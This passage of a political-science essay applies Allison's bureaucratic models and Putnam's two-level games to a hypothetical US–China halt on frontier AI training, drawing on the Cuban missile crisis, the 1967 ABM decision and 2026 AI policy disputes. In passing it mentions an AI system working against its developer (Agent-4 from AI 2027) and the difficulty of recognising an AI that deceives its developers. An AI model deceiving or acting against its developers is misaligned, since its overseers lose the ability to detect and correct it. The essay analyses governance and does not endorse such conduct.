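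The corrected story supports Model II better than the original did. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, received inconclusive reports overnight that the ships were turning. It did not tell the Navy's command centre until 10:40 a.m. on 24 October, nearly 32 hours after the ships had turned around. Kennedy's advisers had spent that morning expecting to intercept ships that were already heading home. The same day, the State Department warned Moscow that the Navy would drop practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Nobody passed the warning on to the submarine crews, who had nuclear torpedoes and heard explosions all around them.

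### What it predicts for AI scenarios

A government that depends on routines may get late or confused warning of a rival's progress even when its staff have most of the facts. Suppose a Chinese company secretly starts a training run that breaks the halt agreement. American trade officials might notice odd chip purchases, the NSA might intercept a few messages, and government testers might find the company's latest public model better than expected. The trade officials would probably suspect smuggling, and the NSA might suspect a hacking operation. Combining the evidence could take a month, as it did with the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

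The American government would then probably respond with a tool it already had, such as sanctions, export controls or a cyberattack. A recent case fits this prediction. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the two governments' AI institutions, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials feared that hostile users could get round the model's safeguards, and they dealt with this new problem by using a power designed for exports. The analysis suggests that the ban may have encouraged other countries to consider Chinese models instead.

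Some dangers may also have no agency clearly responsible for them. Counter-intelligence officers look for foreign spies, cyber agencies look for intruders, and product regulators look for faulty goods. An AI system that works against its own developer, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, partly resembles all three, so each agency could reasonably assume that another was handling it.

Agencies and companies might also carry out an order faithfully but defeat its purpose. If the halt agreement bans training runs above a certain size, a company could split its work into smaller runs, and inspectors who had learned to measure each run would report that it was complying. Allison also expected organisations to continue projects well after the costs exceeded the benefits, because their own standing was at stake. Chinese laboratories might therefore keep their teams together and continue building data centres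 during a halt, which American analysts could mistake for a plan to cheat.

Model II also changes what an analyst would want to know about deterrence by sabotage. Allison argued that the risk of nuclear attack usually depended less on the balance of forces than on who could launch a missile and what happened when forces went on alert. Similarly, an analyst assessing the threat to a data centre should ask what Chinese cyber units have practised and whose approval they need. A threat is less credible if no unit has prepared to carry it out, but a unit that has prepared too thoroughly could carry out the sabotage by accident.

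### Who can test models, and who can stop them

Asia Society says that in both countries the officials who know most about testing advanced AI have little power, while those with power lack the skills to test it. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Its account covers events up to June 2026, and it says the American arrangements are changing fast. The table summarises what it reports about the main bodies.

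| Body | What it does about frontier AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements | Cannot license a model or delay its release |
| NSA | Assesses cyber threats and has offensive and defensive cyber skills | Does intelligence work and has less experience of testing models in general |
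| Office of the National Cyber Director; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Coordinate cyber policy and protect critical infrastructure | Concentrate on cyber defence |
| National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories | Have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 | Test for nuclear and radiological dangers |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models | Concentrates on online content, algorithms and data |
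| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | Does not specialise in frontier risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans investment and data centres | Is not mainly a technical agency |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Represents China in AI talks | Relies on outside experts and cannot direct other ministries |
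| Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security | Handle intelligence, cybercrime and network security | See AI mainly as a security matter |
| PLA | Looks for military uses of commercial advances | Reports through a separate military channel |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects research institutes that study AI risks | Does not test models itself and has no formal authority |

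CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it depends on their cooperation and on the administration's support. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

The security agencies have more authority, but not over the release of AI models. According to Asia Society, no American agency has clear power to decide when a model needs government review, let alone to block it. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing certain models, but participation is voluntary, and several agencies wanted to lead the process. Under the order, security agencies and CAISI test mainly for cyber capabilities, so a model with only average hacking skills could escape review even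 if it were unusually good at designing pathogens.

A Chinese regulator, the CAC, can hold back public AI services because it has to clear them first. But the CAC developed around controlling information, and the institutes that know most about frontier risks do not control its decisions. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing these risks in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. A standards committee working under the CAC's guidance now also covers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and loss of control, so the gap may be narrowing. However, Asia Society found no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The research institutes also have no route to the top leadership comparable to the CAC's. Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings to reach the leadership quickly because Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides, has a senior position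 on the party commission above it.

Both countries' checks mostly apply when a company is about to release a system. In many AI scenarios, the danger appears earlier, while the company is using the system for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. If a company never planned to release such a system, there would be no launch date to trigger a review.

Asia Society's evidence is mostly a survey of mandates and personnel. It shows who would have to cooperate in an emergency, but mandates alone do not show how well they would cooperate. Officials sometimes work around gaps like these by phoning someone they know in another agency. The analysis is also meant to explain what the two governments need for successful talks, so it concentrates on what is missing.

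### Can agencies change fast enough?

The main objection is that people can rewrite routines quickly when they are frightened. In the Cuban crisis, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's U-2s within days, and Soviet crews put up camouflage netting soon after Kennedy announced that he had found the missiles. The American nuclear laboratories have since learned to test AI models, which nobody had asked them to do a few years earlier. If a rival seemed close to superintelligence, a government would have a stronger reason to change than almost any agency has had before.

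One reply is that the changes in Cuba often came too late for their original purpose. The Soviets put up netting after the Americans had their photographs, and the plan for a small air strike arrived after Kennedy had chosen the blockade. The nuclear laboratories had an easier task because their staff already understood nuclear weapons and handled secrets. Agencies would find it harder to learn to recognise an AI system that was deceiving its developers, because few officials have experience of anything similar. Their chances of learning in time also depend on the scenario's timetable. If a serious accident comes two years before the most dangerous systems, they have time to hire people and practise, but if the whole race takes six months, they will rely mostly on the staff and routines they already have.

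Leaders also have to know that a routine exists before they can change it. White House tapes from 22 October 1962 record Kennedy trying to make sure that American crews in Turkey would not fire their nuclear missiles without his permission, even if the Soviets attacked them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought existing orders were enough. An official mentioned in passing that such an attack would trigger the "EDP", and Kennedy asked what that was. The official said it was the European Defense Plan, and that it meant nuclear war. Kennedy insisted on a new order for the missiles and got it. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the American fighter-bombers in Turkey, which carried nuclear bombs and could take off within fifteen minutes, and their old orders remained in force.

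## The case for bargaining among officials

Kennedy got his new order for the missiles in Turkey because he knew what he wanted and outranked everyone at the meeting. Presidents are often less certain, and the officials around them may want different things. Allison's Model III, in which officials bargain over policy, is meant for these cases.

### Players, stakes and channels

Allison's players are people in particular jobs. In American foreign policy they include the president, the heads of the main departments, their staff, and the lower-level officials who write most of the proposals. Members of Congress, journalists and lobbyists can join in on particular issues. Each player cares about the national interest as he sees it, but also about his own programmes, friends and career. His power comes from his authority, expertise and allies, his skill in using them, and his reputation for winning.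 Losing damages that reputation, so he has to choose which disputes to enter.

Officials also bargain in a hurry, while dealing with many other problems. An official who thinks the case for a policy is only 51 to 49 has to argue as if he were sure, or he will lose to colleagues who sound certain. A president may therefore hear advice that sounds much more confident than her advisers really are.

Governments have regular routes for deciding each type of question. Allison called these routes action-channels, and they determine who takes part, when, and with what advantages. Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a large Chinese training run during the halt agreement. If the report goes to the Commerce Department as a possible export-control violation, trade officials will draft the options, which will probably include sanctions. If the National Security Council treats the training run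 as a military threat, the Pentagon will draft the options, and a cyberattack becomes more likely.

Sometimes one faction wins. Allison thought that more often the factions pull in different directions and produce a result none of them intended. One American official might accept a halt only if it exempts military projects, another only if it lasts no more than three months, and a third only if companies can keep building data centres. They could end up with a halt that all three consider worse than either a strict halt or no halt at all.

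Allison and Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, developed the model further in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). They distinguished bargaining over a decision from bargaining over how to carry it out. An official who loses the first argument can try again in the second, for instance by interpreting the order narrowly.

Allison also used Model III to question the usual confidence in nuclear deterrence. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, expected six months to a year of victories but had no confidence in a war lasting two or three years. Japan attacked anyway. Allison suggested asking whether any official could solve his own problem by ordering an attack. A Chinese security chief whom Xi blamed for missing an American breakthrough might see sabotage as a way to save his career, even if China as a whole had more to lose than to gain.

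### Kennedy's advisers

The best-known claim associated with Model III is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' opinions follow from their jobs. Allison thought this worked best for budgets and weapons purchases. When the Air Force wanted the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary defended it. The Cuban missile crisis is a harder test of the claim than disputes like this one.

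| Adviser | Job | Preferred response, in Allison's account | Does the job explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads of the armed services | Air strike and invasion | Yes |
| Robert McNamara | Defense secretary | At first, to avoid a crisis over the missiles; then a blockade | No, if he spoke for the military |
| Paul Nitze | Assistant defense secretary | Air strike | Perhaps, but he disagreed with his boss |
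| Dean Rusk | Secretary of state | Air strike | No, if diplomats favour diplomacy |
| John McCone | Director of the CIA | Air strike | Unclear; he had predicted the missiles |
| Robert Kennedy | Attorney general | Blockade | No |
| Dean Acheson | None; a former secretary of state | Air strike | He had no current job to explain it |

In the Cuban missile crisis, only the Joint Chiefs clearly fit the claim that officials' positions follow from their jobs. Robert Kennedy's influence came from being the president's brother, and running the Justice Department gave him no particular view on missiles. Allison allowed for personality and past commitments, but this makes the claim hard to refute, since an analyst can attribute any exception to one or the other. Allison also wrote that Robert Kennedy looked for an alternative to an air strike from the outset, but White House recordings released later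 show him on the first day raising the idea of staging an incident as a pretext for invading Cuba.

The claim better fits the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. In *Policy Preferences and Bureaucratic Position* (1985), the British political scientist Steve Smith found that the main advisers' jobs predicted their views of the mission fairly well. The heads of the military and intelligence agencies supported it, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed it and resigned.

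In Allison's account of the missile crisis, alliances among advisers mattered more than job titles. President Kennedy at first wanted an air strike. By the second evening, the three advisers he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, had united behind a blockade. The Air Force's mistaken belief that it could not carry out a small strike helped their case. Robert Kennedy later said that fourteen people were involved and that if any of six of them had been president, the world might have blown up.

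Politics, as well as slow routines, may have delayed the discovery of the missiles. McCone told Kennedy on 22 August that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to install them. Republicans were attacking Kennedy over Cuba before the November elections, and he was publicly denying that the Soviets had done anything provocative there. McCone then left for his honeymoon and repeatedly telegraphed his suspicions to his deputy. The deputy knew that Kennedy had received the first warning coldly, so he was reluctant to pass the telegrams on outside the CIA.

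### Three officials and three options

Disagreement can affect policy even when everyone is honest, well informed and consistent. Suppose three American officials with equal votes have to choose between racing to superintelligence, slowing down and halting.

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | Slow | Halt |
| B | Slow | Halt | Race |
| C | Halt | Race | Slow |

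Official C could think that AI is too dangerous to build at any speed, but that if the United States builds it anyway, slowing down would only let China build it first.

If the officials vote on two options at a time, race beats slow with the votes of A and C, slow beats halt with the votes of A and B, and halt beats race with the votes of B and C. So every option loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

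The order of the votes therefore determines the policy. If the officials first choose between race and slow, race wins and then loses to halt. If they start with slow and halt, slow wins and then loses to race. If they start with halt and race, halt wins and then loses to slow. In each case the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

Officials who foresee this may vote against their own preferences. In the first sequence, A's honest vote for race leads to a halt, her least favourite outcome. If she votes for slow instead, slow beats race and then beats halt, so she gets her second choice. An observer who saw only the votes might wrongly conclude that A had become more cautious.

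The single-actor model cannot represent this group. It assigns the state one value for each option, and no three numbers can rank race above slow, slow above halt, and halt above race. An outsider who saw the government choose to halt in March and to race in June might think the government was irrational or suspect a trick, even though no official had changed her mind.

Cycles like this require a particular pattern of disagreement. If each official were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would arise in one case out of 18. The cycle disappears if everyone regards slowing down as a compromise, so that nobody ranks it last. For example, if C preferred halt, then slow, then race, slow would beat both alternatives whatever the order.

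American officials do not usually settle such questions by majority vote, and a president can decide alone. If A is the president, she races, and the order in which she considers the three options makes no difference. B and C can affect the outcome only by changing her mind or by controlling which options she is shown. If they can keep racing off her list, she will choose to slow down.

### The 1967 decision on missile defences

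Morton Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972) uses Model III to explain an American decision to build anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. On 18 September 1967 McNamara, still defense secretary, spent much of a speech in San Francisco arguing that the United States should not build a large defense against Soviet missiles. He said the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm it, and both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer. Near the end he announced that the United States would build missile defenses after all, but only a small system to defend against Chinese missiles.

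The Joint Chiefs wanted a large system that would protect American cities from a Soviet attack. Senior senators supported them, including Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. In 1966 Congress had voted money that McNamara had not requested. McNamara and the president's science advisers opposed the large system. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid an open break with McNamara, the Chiefs or Russell. He also had to consider the 1968 election, in which the Republicans could accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

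Johnson discussed the problem with McNamara and the Chiefs in Texas in December 1966. McNamara proposed asking Congress for the money but holding off on deployment while the State Department tried to start arms talks with Moscow. This postponed the argument for several months. In June 1967, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin would not commit to a date for talks, so Johnson no longer had a good reason to wait. He approved a limited system and let McNamara announce it in a speech that argued against a bigger one.

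Each side got part of what it wanted. McNamara could say that the defences were too small to threaten the Soviet Union, while the Chiefs and their allies in Congress could call them a first step towards the large system. Halperin noted that the system's design suited the Chiefs' purpose better than McNamara's. A Soviet analyst who took the speech as a statement of what "the United States" intended could therefore have misjudged what it would build next.

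The single-actor model can explain some of this. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and a government might reasonably have wanted a cheap defence before Chinese missiles could reach America. But this motive does not explain why the man announcing the system spent so much of his speech warning against missile defences, or why his colleagues described its purpose differently.

Halperin worked in the Pentagon at the time, so he knew the participants but may also have shared McNamara's view of them. Johnson made the final decision himself. Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, argued in the same year that Allison's approach gave presidents too little credit or blame for such decisions.

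### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until then. Officials now had to decide who should test such models, and several agencies wanted the job.

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its testing body, CAISI, but within days replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce picked Fall while Burns was still completing new-staff paperwork and training. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.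 Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says he lasted four days.

The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If the *Post* is right, the government may have lost a director who knew the technology well because of this dispute. A single rational actor might also have worried about letting a former Anthropic employee test the company's models, so the episode does not rule out Model I. Fall resigned in July after three months, and Commerce gave no reason, Reuters reported in *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*.

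The White House was drafting an executive order on AI testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes Commerce officials fighting national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role, a dispute one source called a "knife fight". On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the White House had CAISI delete the announcement a few days later because it would conflict with the planned order. CAISI's staff were also no longer welcome at meetings between agencies.

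Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who runs a White House office on cyber policy, disagreed over who should do what. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent worried Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), unnamed sources say that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokeswoman told Axios that the two were working closely together.

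Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. Sacks had given up his post as the White House's AI adviser but could still influence a decision. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June.

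The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main work of designing the tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce, Cairncross and the president's science adviser have only a consulting role in the design. The order does not mention CAISI.

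BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's period of voluntary access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. The draft also told the agencies to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that contains CAISI, whereas the signed order told them to consult the commerce secretary "through" the director. The second change gives the secretary a formal role in the process but does not improve the testing of AI.

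A single-actor explanation fits the final text reasonably well. The president wanted some testing without slowing American companies down, and a voluntary 30-day window offers both. The single-actor explanation accounts less well for why he cancelled one signing and then approved nearly the same document twelve days later, or why the order left out the body that already had testing agreements with the companies. The official text confirms how the agencies divided the work, but the reasons given for the division come largely from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to make their rivals look bad.

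Within two weeks of the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls on Anthropic described earlier. According to Axios, this put him back at the centre of AI policy after colleagues had doubted him. The order had given him only a consulting role, but his department already controlled exports and did not need the Treasury or the NSA to agree. An analyst who knew about this second action-channel would have been slower to conclude that Commerce had lost.

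According to Gold, officials still disagreed after the order about whether the NSA or CAISI should do the testing. Some favoured the NSA, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. CAISI had about 30 employees and an annual budget of less than $15 million.

### Bargaining in China

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of bargaining inside the Chinese government in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied large energy projects and found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. Many of these bodies had the same formal rank, so they could not give each other orders. A project could stall unless its supporters won over the other bodies involved or persuaded someone senior to intervene. Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism".

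The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze was one of their cases. Water and power officials wanted the dam, and provincial leaders disagreed about who would benefit and whose land would flood. In the 1980s the central government approved a reservoir level of 150 metres in principle. The city of Chongqing then argued for 180 metres, which would let large ships reach its port, and the final level was 175 metres. A single actor might also have chosen that level after weighing shipping against flooding, but the negotiations show whose interests pushed it up.

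Andrew Mertha updated the theory in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He found that journalists, activists and officials from less powerful agencies had also learned to influence policy. In some disputes over dams, they won delays or cancellations by finding allies inside the government and presenting their cause in terms that leaders could accept. In another dispute, large protests failed to stop construction.

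Something similar seems to happen with AI. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that scholars and companies had helped to shape several Chinese rules. For instance, the company Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" for the technology behind deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.

China loosened its rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Chinese companies and legal scholars objected. That July, seven government bodies, including ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning, issued the final rules. These required companies only to take effective measures to improve their data, and exempted systems not offered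 to the public.

Model III predicts this when bodies that care about growth join a decision that a censorship agency began. But the party's top leaders had called for faster AI development in late April, so the regulators may simply have been following their instructions. Chinese rules on public chatbots are also easier to study than secret decisions about military AI, where Xi's centralisation of power may leave less room for bargaining.

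### Too many variables?

Bendor and Hammond wanted analysts to be clearer about their assumptions. A model can have one decision-maker or several. They may share goals or have conflicting ones, be fully or partly rational, and have good or poor information. Allison changed several of these assumptions at once when he moved from Model I to Model III. If Model III then explains an event better, an analyst cannot easily tell which change made the difference. The voting cycle above, for example, needs only conflicting goals and a voting rule, and it occurs even though all three officials are perfectly rational.

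They also argued that Allison neglected hierarchy. A president appoints most of her senior advisers and can dismiss them, so she is not bargaining with equals. And they complained that Model III includes so many factors, from personality to deadlines, that it is hard to say what the model rules out.

The 2026 order illustrates the problem. Suppose security officials wanted 90 days of access, industry's allies wanted 14, and the final figure was an average of the two, weighted by each side's power. An outcome of 30 days would mean that the security side had about 21 percent of the power, because 14 + 0.21 × 76 is about 30. But a different percentage would have fitted an outcome of 60 days just as well. The calculation is a test only if the analyst estimates each side's power before she knows the result.

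Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, built a forecasting model that uses three numbers for each player: what they want, how much influence they have and how much they care. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported in *FACTIONS and Policon* (1987) that forecasts of this kind were correct about as often as those of the agency's analysts, and were more precise. His evidence suggests that bargaining models can make useful predictions if someone limits the variables and fixes their values in advance. However, the numbers came from experts who knew the countries well, and outsiders could not check most of the cases.

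Defenders also reply that action-channels shorten the list of players a forecaster must consider. The June order names the agencies that design the tests and the official who decides which models the tests cover. A forecaster could have used it to identify the main participants in the next dispute before it began, though she might still have missed Lutnick's use of export controls. For a secret Chinese decision about superintelligence, she might not know who took part.

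## The case for two-level games

Allison's Model III covers bargaining inside one government at a time. A halt agreement would need bargaining inside two governments and between them, and each negotiation would change what was possible in the others. Putnam's two-level game analyses these negotiations together. It can explain why two leaders who both want a deal fail to get one, and why a government sometimes agrees to a policy that most of its officials oppose.

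### The Bonn summit

Putnam began with a meeting of the leaders of seven large economies in Bonn in July 1978. The American government wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to raise growth in other countries too. The Germans and Japanese answered that prudent countries should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained that the United States imported too much oil, partly because it held domestic oil prices below the world level.

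At Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised a stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept nearly all of these promises.

In each country, a minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. An analyst using one actor per state could overlook these minorities and call the deal an ordinary exchange, in which each country gave up something to get something it valued more. Officials in Schmidt's office favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry and the banks. Schmidt privately agreed with them and "let himself be pushed". Japan's trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry, where one official attributed the outcome to 70 percent foreign pressure and 30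 percent internal politics. American negotiators invited other governments to press the United States harder about oil.

Putnam concluded that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary. He acknowledged that it is hard to establish what the governments would have done without the summit, and one well-documented success can't show how often this happens.

### Ratification and win-sets

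In Putnam's metaphor, each leader sits at a table with foreign leaders, and behind her is a second table with legislators, agencies, interest groups and her own advisers. A move that makes sense at one table may be a mistake at the other. She can describe a deal differently to each audience, but both will see the same result, such as whether oil prices rise.

Putnam called the talks between leaders Level I and the decision at home Level II. The two overlap in practice, since leaders consult people at home before they negotiate and may abandon a deal they expect those people to reject. He used "ratification" to mean any decision at home, formal or informal, that a deal needs to take effect. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that it will cut spending and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even though nobody held a vote. Ratifying the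 halt agreement might therefore include both a vote in the Senate and a decision by the Pentagon to let inspectors into its data centres.

Ratifiers can only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the international talks. They therefore compare the deal with having no deal, rather than with the one they would like best. A country's win-set is the set of agreements its ratifiers would accept, and the leaders can reach a deal only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

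### How long should the halt last?

Suppose the United States and China have settled everything in the halt agreement except how long the halt will last. The United States is ahead, so American leaders want a short halt that gives China less time to catch up. Chinese leaders want a longer one, and think a very short halt would not justify letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. The American president will accept at most 12 months, and the Chinese leader will accept no less than 4. If they split the difference, they agree on 8.

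| Whose consent the deal needs | Lengths that all of them accept | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | 4 to 12 months | 8 |
| The leaders and an American ratifier who accepts at most 6 | 4 to 6 months | 5 |
| The same, and a Chinese security body that needs at least 7 | None | None |
| The same, after a concession lowers the security body's minimum to 5 | 5 to 6 months | 5.5 |

The American ratifier makes a deal less likely but improves its terms for Washington. The president can truthfully say that she would accept 8 months but could never get it ratified. Once the Chinese security body also requires a longer halt, no length satisfies everyone. Both leaders would still accept any length from 4 to 12 months, so an analyst who knew only their views would forecast a deal.

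A concession to the security body can rescue the agreement. Suppose the security body fears that inspectors will spy, but would accept 5 months if instruments monitored the data centres remotely. Letting Chinese companies buy more American chips might be worth more to China as a whole, but it would not reduce this fear. Putnam argued that negotiators should judge a side payment (an extra benefit offered in return for support) by how much it raises the chance of ratification. For instance, the Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal treaty.

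This suggests a way to test the model against Model I. If states are single actors, a state should offer whatever the other country values most relative to what the state gives up. If leaders are playing a two-level game, they should aim concessions at ratifiers in the other country who are close to changing their minds, and offer few to people who already support the deal or never will. Putnam thought the frequency of such targeting would be a crucial test of the two approaches.

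### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

People who would lose little if talks failed are harder to satisfy. For this reason, Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Many American legislators seem to think that the United States can win an AI race, so they may expect to lose little without a deal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects some of their statements. At a Senate hearing that year, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to win. Statements at a hearing are weak evidence of how a senator would vote on a particular deal, especially after a serious accident.

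The size of the win-set also depends on whether people at home disagree about how much to demand or about what to demand. If all Americans want the shortest possible halt and differ only in how long a halt they would accept rather than have none, the hawks shrink the win-set. Disagreement about what to demand can enlarge it. Putnam illustrated this with a voting example, which fits a choice between a halt that exempts military projects and one that covers everything.

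| Share of legislators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | Exempt the military | No deal | Cover everything |
| 45 percent | Cover everything | No deal | Exempt the military |
| 10 percent | Cover everything | Exempt the military | No deal |

Either deal would beat no deal by 55 percent to 45. Now suppose 90 percent hold the views in the top row and 10 percent hold those in the bottom row. The halt with a military exemption passes unanimously, but the halt that covers everything gets only 10 percent. The divided legislature would ratify both deals and the more united one would ratify only one, so the divided country is more likely to find a deal that the other side also accepts.

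Voting rules also change the win-set. An American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Suppose 34 senators would accept a halt of at most 6 months and the other 66 would accept up to 10. A treaty could then impose a halt of at most 6 months. If the president could instead use a law that needed only a simple majority, the halt could last up to 10 months, which would be enough to satisfy a Chinese security body that insisted on at least 7. The easier procedure would make a deal possible, but on terms that suited China better.

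Foreign governments have a stake in how the United States approves agreements. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not abolish it. In 1974, partly to reassure other countries, Congress passed a trade act that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on a finished trade deal.

Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set by adding issues. Suppose several senators oppose a halt but would accept one if China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets. Congress could not offer them this guarantee, because only Beijing controls Chinese exports. Putnam called this synergistic linkage. It changes the options available at home without changing anyone's preferences. It was part of the Bonn deal, since faster growth abroad meant more jobs in American export industries.

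Pressure from abroad can also change minds, an effect Putnam called reverberation. One reluctant German was persuaded to support the stimulus in 1978 because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, supported it. But Putnam expected a backlash to be more likely when the pressure came from an adversary. This is a problem for the halt agreement, because a Chinese campaign for a halt could discredit the Americans who already wanted one. The same message might work better coming from Britain, Japan or American scientists.

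### When weakness at home helps abroad

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to make concessions. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, and Putnam built it into his model. During talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. In the halt example, the American ratifier moves the midpoint from 8 months to 5. But a ratifier who accepted at most 3 months would leave the president with no agreement.

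The size of the advantage depends on how the leaders bargain. Instead of splitting the difference, they could follow a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash and choose the length that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If each leader values every month equally, they maximise (12 − m)(m − 4), where m is the number of months. Without ratifiers, this also gives 8. With an American limit of 6, it gives 6, while splitting the difference gives 5. A limit of 10 would make no difference under Nash's rule, because the leaders would have chosen 8 anyway.

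Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, used Nash's rule to study trade deals. They found that a hawkish legislature helps its negotiator only if it is not too hawkish. They then added an election, which left the executive unsure what the next legislature would accept. As the gap between the executive and the legislature grew, ratification failed more often and the executive lost influence over the foreign country. A president who signed a halt just before congressional elections might be in this position. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that they applied Nash's rule in a way that left out some of the compromise one should expect.

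The effect of a domestic constraint also depends on who is uncertain about it. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguished uncertainty between countries from uncertainty within one. If the American president knows what her ratifier will accept and the Chinese leader does not, the constraint may or may not strengthen her position, but she will not sign a deal that she knows will fail at home. If she does not know either, she might sign a deal that is then rejected.

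Suppose both leaders think the American limit is equally likely to be 6 months or 10, and the Chinese leader can make one final offer. An offer of 6 is certain to pass and gives him 2 months more than his minimum. An offer of 10 gives him 6 months more than his minimum but passes only half the time, so its average gain is 3 months. He therefore offers 10, the president signs, and half the time the ratifier rejects the deal. He would take this gamble whenever he thought the chance of the higher limit was above one in three.

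The president may still be better off with the uncertain ratifier. Without one, the Chinese leader would have offered her 12 months, which she values no more than having no deal. With one, she has an even chance of a halt 2 months shorter than her limit. This fits Iida's finding that a constrained negotiator can gain on average even when ratification may fail. The uncertain ratifier is much worse for someone who cares mainly about whether a halt happens.

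In most of this work, only one side had to satisfy people at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, studied the case where both do, which is closer to a US–China negotiation. If one negotiator is tightly constrained and the other only slightly or moderately, the tightly constrained one gets a better deal than if neither were constrained. But when the negotiators have incomplete information, the opposite can happen. They can also delay so long that both end up worse off than without constraints.

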